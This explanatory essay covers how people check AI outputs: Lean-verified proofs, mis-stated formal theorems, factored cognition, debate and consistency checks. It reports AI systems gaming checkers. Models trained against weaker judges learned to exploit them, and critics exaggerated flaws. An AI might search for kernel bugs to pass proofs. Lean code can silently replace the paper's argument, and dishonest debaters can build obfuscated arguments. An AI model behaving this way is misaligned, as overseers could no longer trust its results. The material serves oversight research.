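Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* concedes that having one program approve an AI system's proof, with no human confirmation, "sounds worryingly circular", but argues that the two programs are of very different kinds. A language model produces text from statistical patterns, while a kernel applies fixed rules regardless of how plausible the argument sounds. Several kernels in different programming languages can also check each other.

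The reply is sound for ordinary mistakes. If a language model makes an error in algebra, the kernel will reject the step, however confident the model sounds. But the Collatz disproof shows that a proof can pass two kernels and still be wrong if its author searches for bugs. An AI system trained to get proofs past Lean might do this without being asked. One reader of Computational Complexity thought that bugs in Lean show up only in deliberately constructed examples, and another answered that an unsupervised swarm of AI agents might well construct one.

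Claims to have proved famous conjectures are usually wrong, so a checker for them needs an extremely low false acceptance rate. Nobody has measured this rate for a kernel on proofs designed to exploit it.

For the Riemann proof, the best evidence against a hidden exploit comes from con-leche and con-ron, because a bug in Lean's kernel would not make a checker that has been proved correct accept a false proof. The rewritten proof is further evidence, because Sernau replaced some parts with entirely new arguments, which would probably have removed any exploit in those parts of the original. This evidence would be stronger if a different team had rewritten the proof with a different AI system.

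James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields medalist, told *The New York Times* that he was "98 or 99 percent certain" of the proof, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. Hales's referees gave a similar figure. After the results of the checks came in, Sutherland put the chance that something was wrong at "approximately zero", according to Xataka. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto also thinks the proof is very probably correct, but says no human understands it yet.

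### Proofs attached to AI answers

Some researchers want AI systems to supply formal proofs with everyday answers too. Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) call this proof-carrying output in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*. It extends proof-carrying code, a 1990s idea in which a program comes with a proof that it obeys certain safety rules.

In this scheme, an authority publishes a precise rule φ that a computer can always evaluate. For an input x and an output y, φ(x, y) equals 1 if the output complies with the rule and 0 if it doesn't. In a tax calculation, x might be a person's signed financial documents, y the tax due, and φ the tax law written as a formal rule. The AI system returns y with a proof that φ(x, y) = 1, and an independent program checks the proof.

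Before acting on the answer, the user records a cryptographic commitment to the question, the rule, the answer, the proof, the time and the version of the checker. The commitment hides these details until an audit, and the user can't later change them or deny having had them. The commitment matters because a valid proof doesn't show when someone obtained it or whether they relied on it.

Avni and colleagues built working examples for tax calculations, self-driving cars and the transparency of recommendations. The method can't certify free-form prose, such as legal advice or an explanation of a diagnosis. It also can't establish that the inputs are true or that φ matches the intent of the law. If a taxpayer leaves out half of their income, the system can return the wrong tax with a valid proof.

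## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

When mathematicians use a proof assistant, a person has to judge whether the formal version matches what was meant, just as when an authority turns tax law into a formal rule. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls this judgment the crucial part of verification that humans must still do.

Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone trying to state it in Lean might write this:

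`theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (big : 2 < n) (even : ∀ k : ℕ, n = 2 * k) : ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ n = p + q`

The hypotheses are meant to be that n is greater than 2 and even, and the conclusion is that n is the sum of two primes. An even number is twice *some* whole number, which Lean writes with ∃, but the author typed ∀, which means "for every". The hypothesis called `even` therefore requires n to be twice 0, twice 1, twice 2 and so on, all at once, which is impossible.

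The proof then takes one line:

`by have h := even 0; exfalso; omega`

The proof sets k to 0, so n is 0, which contradicts the hypothesis that n is greater than 2. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepts the theorem. The proof contains no `sorry` and no suspicious axioms, and a perfect kernel would accept it too, because the statement is true, although it doesn't apply to any number.

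*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a subtler example. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers, defines r as 1/(n + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. There is no such n, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution, so r doesn't exist either. But Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function makes n equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and Lean proves the identity.

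Descriptive names don't guarantee that a formal statement says what was meant. The Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026) records a January 2026 discussion about whether Lean could settle a bet over a claimed proof about the equations of fluid flow. It quotes a theorem with the conclusion `¬ ExistenceOfSmoothSolution problem`. The kernel treats these names as labels, so the theorem means that no smooth solution exists only if `ExistenceOfSmoothSolution` and `problem` are defined correctly. To check that, a reader has to look up both definitions and everything they depend on.

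### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize Problems is whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it can, and published a 166-page paper and a Lean version.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the winning group of about 10,000 AI agents ran on an unreleased model. The proof was ready about 88 hours after the first agents started. The company's GPT-6 Astra model took another 17 hours to write the Lean version and get it through the checker.

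The formalisation was very fast. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook starts from a 2005 estimate that a person needs 40 hours to formalise one page of an undergraduate textbook. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, 166 pages would take 132,800 hours. Cook concludes that the cost has fallen by four orders of magnitude, but this compares people's working hours with the running time of a large computer system. One of his readers put the computing cost at $1–2 million, or roughly a tenth of what the people would have cost.

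Mathematicians found the paper almost unreadable. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said it was "not written for humans", according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on the same problem with Levent Alpöge, called it "a terribly written paper". But Gómez-Serrano said the community seemed to agree that the proof was correct because the Lean code had compiled. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports that Gregory Eyink of Johns Hopkins University doubted that anyone had completely verified the proof "on the human side".

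### The official problem and the one experts cared about

Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the official description of the problem in 2000. It contains four statements, and a proof of any one would settle the prize question. In statements A and B, no external force acts on the fluid, and it always keeps flowing smoothly. In C and D, the fluid can blow up, and a smooth external force may act on it. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D.

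Most specialists had been thinking about fluids without such a force. *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026) reports that three mathematicians have since proved that OpenAI's method needs a very contrived force, unlike anything in the real world. "The most important problem is unsolved," says Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago, although he accepts that the prize problem is settled.

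A and C are both true if fluids can blow up only when something pushes them in exactly the right way. A Lean statement could therefore match Fefferman's text perfectly and still not address the question Silvestre cares about. Woit's objection to OpenAI's Yang–Mills result is different, because he argues that the result doesn't satisfy the official text.

Not everyone thinks the force makes the result less interesting. Diego Córdoba, whose work with Luis Martínez-Zoroa laid the basis for the proof, points out that every known fluid is under some external force. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled".

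### A correct formal proof of a badly argued theorem

Even if the formal statement is right, the written proof may not be. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrated this with the following theorem:

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

They wrote a deliberately wrong proof, which factorises the left-hand side as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that neither factor is negative. At x = 0 this product is −1, but the left-hand side is 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which can't be negative when x is at least −1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to turn the wrong proof into Lean, it found the correct factorisation and returned a proof that compiled. Anyone who took the Lean code as confirmation of the original argument would have been mistaken.

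In another test, they supplied a correct proof and received a different correct proof. Bastounis and colleagues then looked for similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work and found one in Lemma 8.6, which concerns a smooth function F on a square whose opposite edges are joined. An operation N takes the rate of change of a function in a fixed direction, and N⁻¹ reverses this. Write ‖F‖ₘ for the largest size that F or any of its derivatives up to order m reaches. The two versions are then:

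OpenAI's paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
Closest Lean theorem: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The constants C and K can depend on m but not on F. To control the first m derivatives of N⁻¹F, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of F, while the Lean theorem uses m + 5.

Both proofs break F into waves of different frequencies. Reversing N can amplify a wave roughly in proportion to its frequency, which cancels the benefit of one of the extra derivatives. In the paper, the other three derivatives make the contribution of a wave with frequency k shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³, just fast enough for the total to be finite in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses a sum whose terms shrink like the inverse fourth power, so it needs a fifth derivative.

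The Lean proof works with a weaker bound because F has derivatives of every order. The paper's stronger bound looks right too. The mismatch matters because Lean has never checked the bound that readers of the paper see.

The other detailed example is a bound on an effect of pressure, labelled (10.19) in the paper. The Lean proof uses a different method and gets an expression with an additional quantity. The Lean bound holds at every moment, while the paper's holds only at almost every moment. It isn't clear which version is stronger overall.

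Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct but doesn't verify the paper's argument, which therefore needs the same scrutiny as any other. They do not claim that the written proof is false. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two different proofs. Deutschlandfunk Nova reports that the company confirmed the mismatch, which the team had noticed only after two weeks of detailed checking.

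OpenAI described the code as formalisations of "the results presented in" the paper. That is accurate if "results" means the main theorems, but a reader could easily take the word to include the lemmas and their proofs.

Lean code is likely to differ from the written argument whenever an AI system keeps revising the code until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the code proves the formal statement, not whether it follows the written argument. If that argument contains a mistake, a faithful translation will fail, so the system has to use a different argument to succeed.

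### Why no program can always translate faithfully

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that perfect translation is impossible in principle. They return to the textbook example but replace x + y = n with an arbitrary polynomial equation that contains n and at least nine other unknowns. The textbook again defines n as the smallest number for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. Such a number exists for only some equations. A faithful translator has to know whether it exists, because if it doesn't, the translator should refuse to translate the passage as a true statement.

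No program can decide, for every equation, whether it has a solution. This is as hard as the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem in all cases. The translator has a harder task, which is to decide whether at least one of infinitely many equations has no solution. Even a machine that could solve the halting problem could not always do this. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that, in general, faithful translation is harder than any computational problem.

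We can learn little from this about how often an AI system will mistranslate a normal theorem. It rules out a translator that gives the right verdict on every possible text, and human translators can't do that for these equations either. A system could also decline to give a verdict, or add "assuming that such an n exists" and leave the reader to decide whether to accept that assumption. The mistakes people have found so far are much more ordinary.

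### How often formal statements are wrong

In 2025 Azim Ospanov, Farzan Farnia and Roozbeh Yousefzadeh examined miniF2F, a widely used collection of 488 competition problems with formal statements. Researchers had reported that AI systems could translate up to 97% of such problems correctly and prove 69% of the formal statements. If these rates were independent, a system that started from the ordinary wording should have solved about 67% of the problems, but the best result was about 36%.

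They traced much of the shortfall to mismatches between the ordinary and formal wording, which affected more than half of the problems. After they corrected both versions, the best result rose to 70%. The errors had persisted even though people wrote the formal statements and researchers had used them for years.

In spring 2026 Meta said that its AI system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 500,000 lines of code. It reported that the system had formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who went through that book's statements and could not find one without a fatal error. Another Lean user, Brian Nugent, looked at the algebraic geometry and found that the system had proved about 60% of the book, exactly the part that was already in Mathlib.

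McCarthy's verdict covers only one of the 26 books, so it doesn't give an error rate for all of them. But Meta's project relied mainly on other AI systems to check the translations for faithfulness. If McCarthy is right, those systems accepted wrong translations throughout that book.

Faithfulness can also be the wrong goal. *Annals of Mathematics* has printed theorems that omit a necessary assumption. Perfectly faithful translations of these theorems would be impossible to prove, so a useful translator has to work out what the author meant and depart from the text.

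### Checking the statement

The most reliable remedy is to keep what people have to read as short as possible. The Riemann hypothesis was close to an ideal case, because its one-line statement was in Mathlib before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof work. A statement about fluids needs definitions of velocity, pressure, smoothness and energy, and the author could get any of them wrong.

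People can also test a statement before trusting it. They can catch an impossible hypothesis by trying to give an example that satisfies all the hypotheses. For the Goldbach statement, it would be quick to prove that 4 does if the symbol were correct, but the attempt would fail at once with the wrong symbol. People can also check a definition by proving that it has the properties mathematicians expect, as Mathlib does for the zeta function. An AI system could try to prove the statement's negation. None of these tests guarantees that the statement is right, but each would expose a common kind of mistake.

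Another proposal is back-translation, in which a second system turns the Lean code into ordinary language and someone compares the result with the original. Bastounis and colleagues object that this doesn't solve the problem, because people still have to know that the second translation is faithful. That objection is serious for a long proof, but back-translation can still be a useful filter for a short statement, since a mistake will go undetected only if the second system misses it or makes another mistake that hides it. This could easily happen if the code contained the name `goldbach` and the system wrote out the familiar conjecture from memory, so it would be sensible to remove such names first.

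Back-translation can also give mathematicians something to read when a company publishes only code. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* notes that other groups began using AI agents to write explanations of OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof within hours of the Lean release. Such an explanation at least starts from the proof Lean has checked, but readers still have to make sure its author hasn't replaced a step without saying so.

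Companies could do more of this work before they publish. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have released its Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had been verified in Lean. Buzzard told mathematicians at the Royal Society in October that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

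### Verified software with bugs

Programmers have faced this problem for longer. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions for a processor. CompCert, a compiler for C, comes with a proof in Coq that the instructions it produces behave as the original program should. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested CompCert with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs and checks whether they behave differently when compiled by different compilers.

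"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports that every compiler tested silently produced wrong instructions for some programs. In CompCert, a formally verified C compiler, these errors came from parts that the proof did not cover. About six years of processor time spent testing a later version revealed no such errors, which is strong evidence that the proof was worth the effort.

CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor contained a mistake. Some instructions contain a number that has to fit into 16 bits, so it can't be lower than −32,768. The description left out this limit, and CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432. The instruction was valid according to the description, but no PowerPC processor could have run it. The assembler, a separate program that turns such instructions into binary code, rejected it.

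In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington examined three formally verified distributed systems. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay consistent even when messages are late or machines fail. The team found 16 bugs. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the systems to the network and storage, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results to users.

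The team found mistakes in the assumptions behind the proofs, but none in the protocols that the proofs covered. One system, Chapar, relied on each message arriving at most once, but its network code could deliver a message twice. The computers would then apply the same update twice and could end up with inconsistent data.

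## Splitting an output into parts people can check

A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so small that a machine can check each one. Few outputs are written in a formal language, but people may still be able to split a legal opinion or a summary of a long report into claims that one person can judge. Each checker sees only a small part, and perhaps nobody sees the whole. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, called this approach factored cognition.

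### A worked tree

Suppose an AI system reads a 900-page report on the collapse of a footbridge and claims that the city council knew the bridge was unsafe. The checkers have no time to read the report, so the system supports its claim with a tree:

- The council knew the bridge was unsafe before it collapsed.
  - A: An inspection found the bridge unsafe.
    - Page 212: "On 3 March the inspector found that the main cable had lost a third of its strength."
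    - Page 640: "A bridge is unsafe if its main cable has lost a quarter of its strength."
  - B: The council had the result before the collapse.
    - Page 377: "The council received the inspector's letter on 9 March."
    - Page 15: "The bridge collapsed on 20 May."

One checker sees only the top claim, A and B, and judges whether A and B together would establish the claim. A second checker sees A with its two quotations, and a third sees B with its two. A text search confirms that the quotations are in the report. If all three checkers accept, the claim passes, though none of them has read more than a few lines.

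Now suppose page 511 describes a second inspector, who told the council in April that the first had misread his instruments and the bridge was safe. Every quotation in the tree is still genuine and every step looks sound, but the council may well have believed the second inspector. The checkers won't learn about him unless someone shows them page 511.

People can use the same kind of tree to answer a question from scratch. One person receives the question about the council and asks others what the inspections found and who saw the results. They split their questions further until each one concerns about a page, and the answers travel back up. A long report would need a great many people. In 2018 Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed iterated amplification, in which an AI model takes over most of their work:

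1. A person splits a question and gives the parts to copies of the model.
2. The person combines the copies' answers into an answer to the original question.
3. The developers train the model to give the combined answer directly.
4. The person repeats the process with the improved model and harder questions.

If the first model can handle one page and the person always splits a text into ten parts, the model could in principle handle ten pages after one round, 100 after two and 1,000 after three. The person never has to read more than ten short answers at a time. But the model also learns any mistakes in those answers, and later rounds build on them.

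### How missed errors add up

Suppose that 2% of the steps in an argument are wrong and that checkers accept 5% of the wrong ones. Each step then has a 0.1% chance of containing an undetected error. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of no undetected errors is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise this to 99%, the chance of an undetected error in each step would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000.

This calculation assumes that undetected errors are independent, meaning that an error in one step doesn't change the chance of an error in another. But real errors often share a cause. If a single misunderstanding always spoils a block of 100 steps, the argument behaves as if it had only ten steps, and the chance of no undetected errors is 99%, but any misunderstanding that goes undetected leaves errors in all 100 steps of its block.

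Independence also matters when several people check the same step. If three checkers each miss 5% of errors independently, all three will miss one error in 8,000, and the whole argument has a more than 99% chance of containing no undetected errors. But if everyone would miss half of the errors that a typical checker misses, adding checkers can never raise that chance above about 61%.

### Ought's film reviews

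Ought (2020) tested factored cognition on much smaller trees, using reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. For each review, an expert read the whole text and wrote a claim about it that they considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then built a tree to support the claim, even if it was false, and a second expert added quotations against it. Judges saw a step without the rest of the tree and estimated how likely its claim was to be true, given the evidence. At least four people judged each step, and a tree passed only if all its steps did.

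Without any evidence, the judges' median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims. With trees of up to two levels, 10 of the 24 true claims passed and only 1 of the 25 false ones did, so passing multiplied the odds that a claim was true by about ten.

That figure is inflated because Ought chose the pass mark after seeing the judgments. Under another reasonable rule, half of the true claims and about a third of the false ones passed, so passing multiplies the odds that a claim is true by only 1.5. Judges also disagreed widely about the same steps. The trees averaged about four steps, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the method would work with a thousand.

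For most of the false claims that passed, the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but he was actually excited about its artistic view of history. The second expert could respond only with quotations from the review, and no quotation could show that evidence was missing.

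Another false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The tree's evidence was the words "kids" and "brats", which the reviewer had used for immature adults. Other parts of the review show that the characters are adults, but these clues are too scattered to fit in a short quotation. People checking the footbridge tree would have the same difficulty if the evidence about the second inspector were spread over fifty pages.

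### Chess advisers who may be lying

An argument for a chess move also splits into parts, because an adviser can go through the opponent's replies one at a time. *Deception Chess* describes an informal experiment on the forum LessWrong in which a weak player had three stronger advisers. One was honest, and the other two secretly wanted the player to lose.

In the first game, the organiser, who was also the honest adviser, estimated the player's rating at 800–900, the advisers' at up to 1600, and the opposing chess program's at 1200–1300. By the Elo formula, the player would score only about 9% against the program without help, but he won. He said he had concentrated on judging the moves, not the advisers, and found this much easier than thinking of moves himself. He still misjudged the advisers, giving a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest one.

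The liars had mostly given good advice to gain his trust, and the program collapsed before they could exploit that trust. One of them talked him out of a queen move by claiming that the queen would be trapped. The liar had made this up, but analysis after the game showed that it was true.

The second player was new to chess, and his advisers were rated about 1900. He lost after capturing a rook and leaving his queen undefended. The honest adviser had insisted this was a terrible blunder, but time was running out. The advisers could rarely discuss more than a move or two with him, so they mostly argued from general principles, and he had no good way to tell which principle mattered in the position.

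The organiser never held a third game. Two games are too few to estimate how often a weak player would be deceived, and the second player was also confused about chess notation. The experiment does illustrate that even when someone else splits an argument into parts, people need enough skill to judge those parts.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. The systems take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In a recursive debate, one system splits its argument into parts, the other picks the part it thinks is wrong, and they repeat the process on that part. An argument of 1,024 steps can be halved ten times to reach a single step, so the judge has to check only that step, provided the opposing system can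 find the flaw.

Tests of debate with human judges have given mixed results. In early trials, people debated questions about long texts, but this did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In a later trial, debates between skilled people helped, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used AI models as judges on code, logic and mathematics. Debate worked better than advice from a single AI, but only for judges above a certain level of ability.

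In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve competition mathematics problems, using a weaker model to judge whether its final answers were right. As training went on, the judge accepted more answers, but the share that were right peaked and then fell. The model had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is the kind of selection described in the first section.

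The researchers then added a critic, which argued to the judge that each solution was wrong. Accuracy no longer fell after its peak, and the peak rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. With no length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, so the researchers set a limit of at most 150 words and penalised critiques that exceeded it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton write in a blog post about the experiment that the critic still used capital letters and insisted that solutions contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". They don't mind if the critic lies, as long as the solutions improve, but they worry that a short limit could keep it from explaining a subtle mistake.

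### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a more fundamental problem from debates between people about physics. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument that both sides knew contained a mistake, but neither side could find it. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments.

Take 2⁶⁷ − 1, which Lucas had shown to be composite long before Cole found its factors. Suppose that in 1890 a dishonest debater claimed it was prime and offered two subclaims:

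1. It has no factor between 2 and one billion.
2. It has no factor between one billion and its square root, which is about 12 billion.

An opponent who trusted Lucas would know that one of these was false, but not which one. If the debater instead divided the numbers up to the square root into 1,000 equal ranges, only one range would contain a factor. An opponent who challenged a range at random would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the right one, and finding the factor took Cole years.

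Barnes and Christiano use a similar example with a much larger number. They don't think the example would cause trouble in practice, because a judge could learn that factoring a number is far harder than testing whether it is prime. An opponent's failure to find a factor is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Barnes and Christiano could not find a similar warning sign in the physics arguments.

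They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater chooses a statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true, and argues that A is true and that A implies F. If A is true, the second part is false, and if A is false, the first part is false. The debater then splits both parts in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 subclaims, exactly one of them false, and nobody knows which.

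An honest argument with 1,024 true subclaims can look almost identical to a flawed one. In both cases, one side says the argument is sound, the other says there is a mistake somewhere, and a subclaim chosen at random will almost certainly pass. In some of the honest physics arguments, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a small claim to decide for the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable.

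They concluded that people can trust two kinds of long argument: those short enough for the debaters to search for a single flaw, and those that fail only if many of their steps are wrong. If an argument fails only when at least a tenth of its steps are wrong, a random sample of 50 steps from a failed argument would include a wrong one more than 99% of the time. If a single wrong step among 1,000 is enough to make the argument fail, a sample of the same size would include that step only 5% of the time.

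Iterated amplification has a similar weakness. A split may include questions the model can't answer, and the person combining the answers may not be able to tell without going through the whole tree.

### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed rules under which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, makes the argument, and the other, the estimator, assigns probabilities. Each round has these steps:

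1. The prover splits the current claim into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator states how likely the subclaims are to be true.
3. The prover chooses a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The two systems continue with that subclaim.

At the end, a person judges a simple claim directly. If the prover is right about the direction of the estimator's error, it gains points, with more points for a larger error. If it is wrong, it loses points.

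In the example of 2⁶⁷ − 1, the estimator could report that exactly one of the two subclaims is false, with a 50% chance for each. The prover hasn't located the factor either, so it can't reliably identify which probability is too high, and on average it gains nothing by challenging them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can always do about this well against a dishonest prover without much more computing power than the prover, as long as each split has only a few parts.

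An honest prover has a different problem when its conclusion depends on many subclaims. Suppose 1,000 subclaims must all be true, and the estimator gives each one a 99.9% chance. The prover can show only that each estimate is 0.1 percentage points too low, but together these small doubts could be enough to reject the conclusion.

The honest prover therefore needs a stable argument, in which small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the whole. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being judged wrongly, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The majority would disappear only if at least a quarter of these favorable studies were discredited, so the conclusion that most studies support the drug has ρ = 4. A conclusion that needs all of 1,000 subclaims has ρ = 1,000.

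If the prover has only unstable arguments, the method rejects them even when they are correct. The proof also assumes that the prover can answer every question in its own argument, and that the person is right about the simple claims at the end. The guaranteed reward for an honest prover is 1/ρ^(d+1) in a debate d levels deep, which can be tiny. With ρ = 4 and five levels, it is 1/4,096 of a point, which may be too little to learn from.

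An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers found and fixed the error and are now co-authors of the paper.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small language models to follow these rules on reading-comprehension questions. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou see this as evidence of a mismatch between the incentives the rules create and what models learn from training, not as a refutation of the theory. They call the failure structural rather than a result of small scale, but they also say that their small models and shallow trees probably contributed. They did not test obfuscated arguments. The incoherent subclaims do show that good rules for judging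 the parts are not enough if a system can't split a claim sensibly.

### Training models to write checkable answers

Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 with school mathematics problems. They trained a small model to judge solutions and a stronger model to write them. The stronger model sometimes had to write correct solutions that the small one would accept, and sometimes wrong solutions that would fool it.

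Over several rounds, the small model became harder to fool. People with limited time also became better at judging solutions meant to be helpful, but worse at catching those written to deceive. A model rewarded only for correct answers solved more problems than one trained this way, but its solutions were harder for people to check.

Kirchner's team trained the judge on problems with known answers, but nobody has such answers for the outputs that most need checking. Kenton and colleagues used known answers only to measure their results, so their experiment is closer to that situation, but they did not test whether people found the solutions easier to follow.

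### Judgments that may have no parts

An AI system's judgment may come from millions of weights learned from examples. People can split the computation into multiplications and additions and check every one, but this shows only that the computer ran the network correctly, not that the weights lead to good judgments. Splitting the case for AlphaGo's move 37 into possible replies would mostly produce more positions that only a strong player can judge.

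Barnes and Christiano distinguish between knowledge gained by reasoning step by step and knowledge gained by seeing patterns in data. A physicist may sense that one approach to a problem will become messy, because many similar problems have, but be unable to give a layperson an argument for it. Barnes and Christiano doubt that debate can check the second kind. Critics of factored cognition add that understanding often means noticing a connection nobody asked about. A checker who sees only two quotations from a long text and then leaves can't realise later that another page matters.

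Supporters reply that even a person thinking about a problem alone works in small steps, and that each new question in a tree can depend on earlier answers. They also expect that much of a model's knowledge can be explained in steps people can follow, even if the model didn't reach its answers that way. Some of Ought's true claims failed because the opinion in a review was spread across whole paragraphs and not stated in any single sentence. Ought thought larger trees could capture such opinions.

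*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an explanation people can judge may exist but be too long for an AI system to write out, even if the system's own reasoning is short. Debaters could then explore only part of it, and obfuscated arguments would become a problem. Barnes and Christiano have therefore also looked for ways to make what a model learns from data trustworthy in general, so that people would not have to check each judgment by splitting it into parts.

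## Finding errors through inconsistency when the right answer is unknown

Even if people can't split an AI system's judgment into parts, they can ask the system related questions and compare its answers. If two answers can't both be right, people can tell that at least one is wrong, even if they don't know the right answer to either question.

Suppose a model predicts that the men's 100-metre world record will be 9.50 seconds in 2032 and 9.55 seconds in 2036. Nobody knows either record yet, but a record can't get slower, so at least one prediction is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, gave such checks a general form. If some inputs x₁, x₂, … stand in a relation P, then the right answers must stand in a relation Q. A model f is consistent if, for all inputs,

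P(x₁, x₂, …) implies Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

In the example, P means the second year is later than the first, and Q means the second time is no longer than the first. The checker only has to tell whether P and Q hold.

### Programs without a test oracle

Software testers have used this idea for decades. A test oracle is their term for any way to tell whether an output is correct. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, Weyuker (1982) argued that testers often have no practical oracle. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed using a program's answer to one test to build more tests, even when the first answer looks right.

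One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points on a map. Its bug is that when it finds a new route to a town, it records the new length even if it already had a shorter one. Take three towns joined by two-way roads:

- Ashby to Barton: 2 km
- Barton to Colby: 9 km
- Ashby to Colby: 5 km

When asked for the shortest distance from Ashby to Colby, the program first records the direct road of 5 km. It then visits Barton, the nearest town, finds a route to Colby of 2 + 9 = 11 km, and replaces the 5 with 11. When asked for the distance from Colby to Ashby, it reaches Ashby by the direct road before it can replace anything, and answers 5 km. The shortest distance must be the same in both directions, so the program has made a mistake. The same test works on a map with a million junctions, where the right answer is much harder to see than it is here.

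The test would miss a different bug. If the program left out the direct road altogether, it would answer 11 km both ways.

### Betting against a forecaster

Contradictory forecasts can cost a forecaster money. Suppose a model gives event A a probability of 0.6, event B 0.5, and "A or B" (at least one of them happens) 0.4. Since "A or B" happens whenever A does, it can't be less likely than A. The full rule is

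max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B))

so the third probability should be between 0.6 and 1.

Suppose the model has to trade at its own probabilities, using tickets that pay $1 if an event happens. A bettor sells it a ticket on A for 60 cents and buys a ticket on "A or B" for 40 cents, which leaves the bettor 20 cents ahead. If A happens, the bettor pays $1 on the first ticket and collects $1 on the second. If neither A nor B happens, both tickets are worthless. The bettor keeps the 20 cents in both cases, and makes $1.20 if only B happens.

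The contradiction also gives a minimum size for the error. The model's probability for A is 0.2 higher than for "A or B", but the correct probability of A can't be higher than that of "A or B", so at least one of the two forecasts must be wrong by 0.1 or more. The bettor can't tell which, and doesn't need to. The model may have underestimated "A or B", or overestimated both A and B.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) applies a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti to AI models. The theorem shows that a set of probabilities allows no guaranteed profit from betting against them exactly when they fit together into a single probability distribution. A computer can search for the most profitable combination of bets, so testers don't need a separate rule for every kind of contradiction.

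### Chess engines that disagree with themselves

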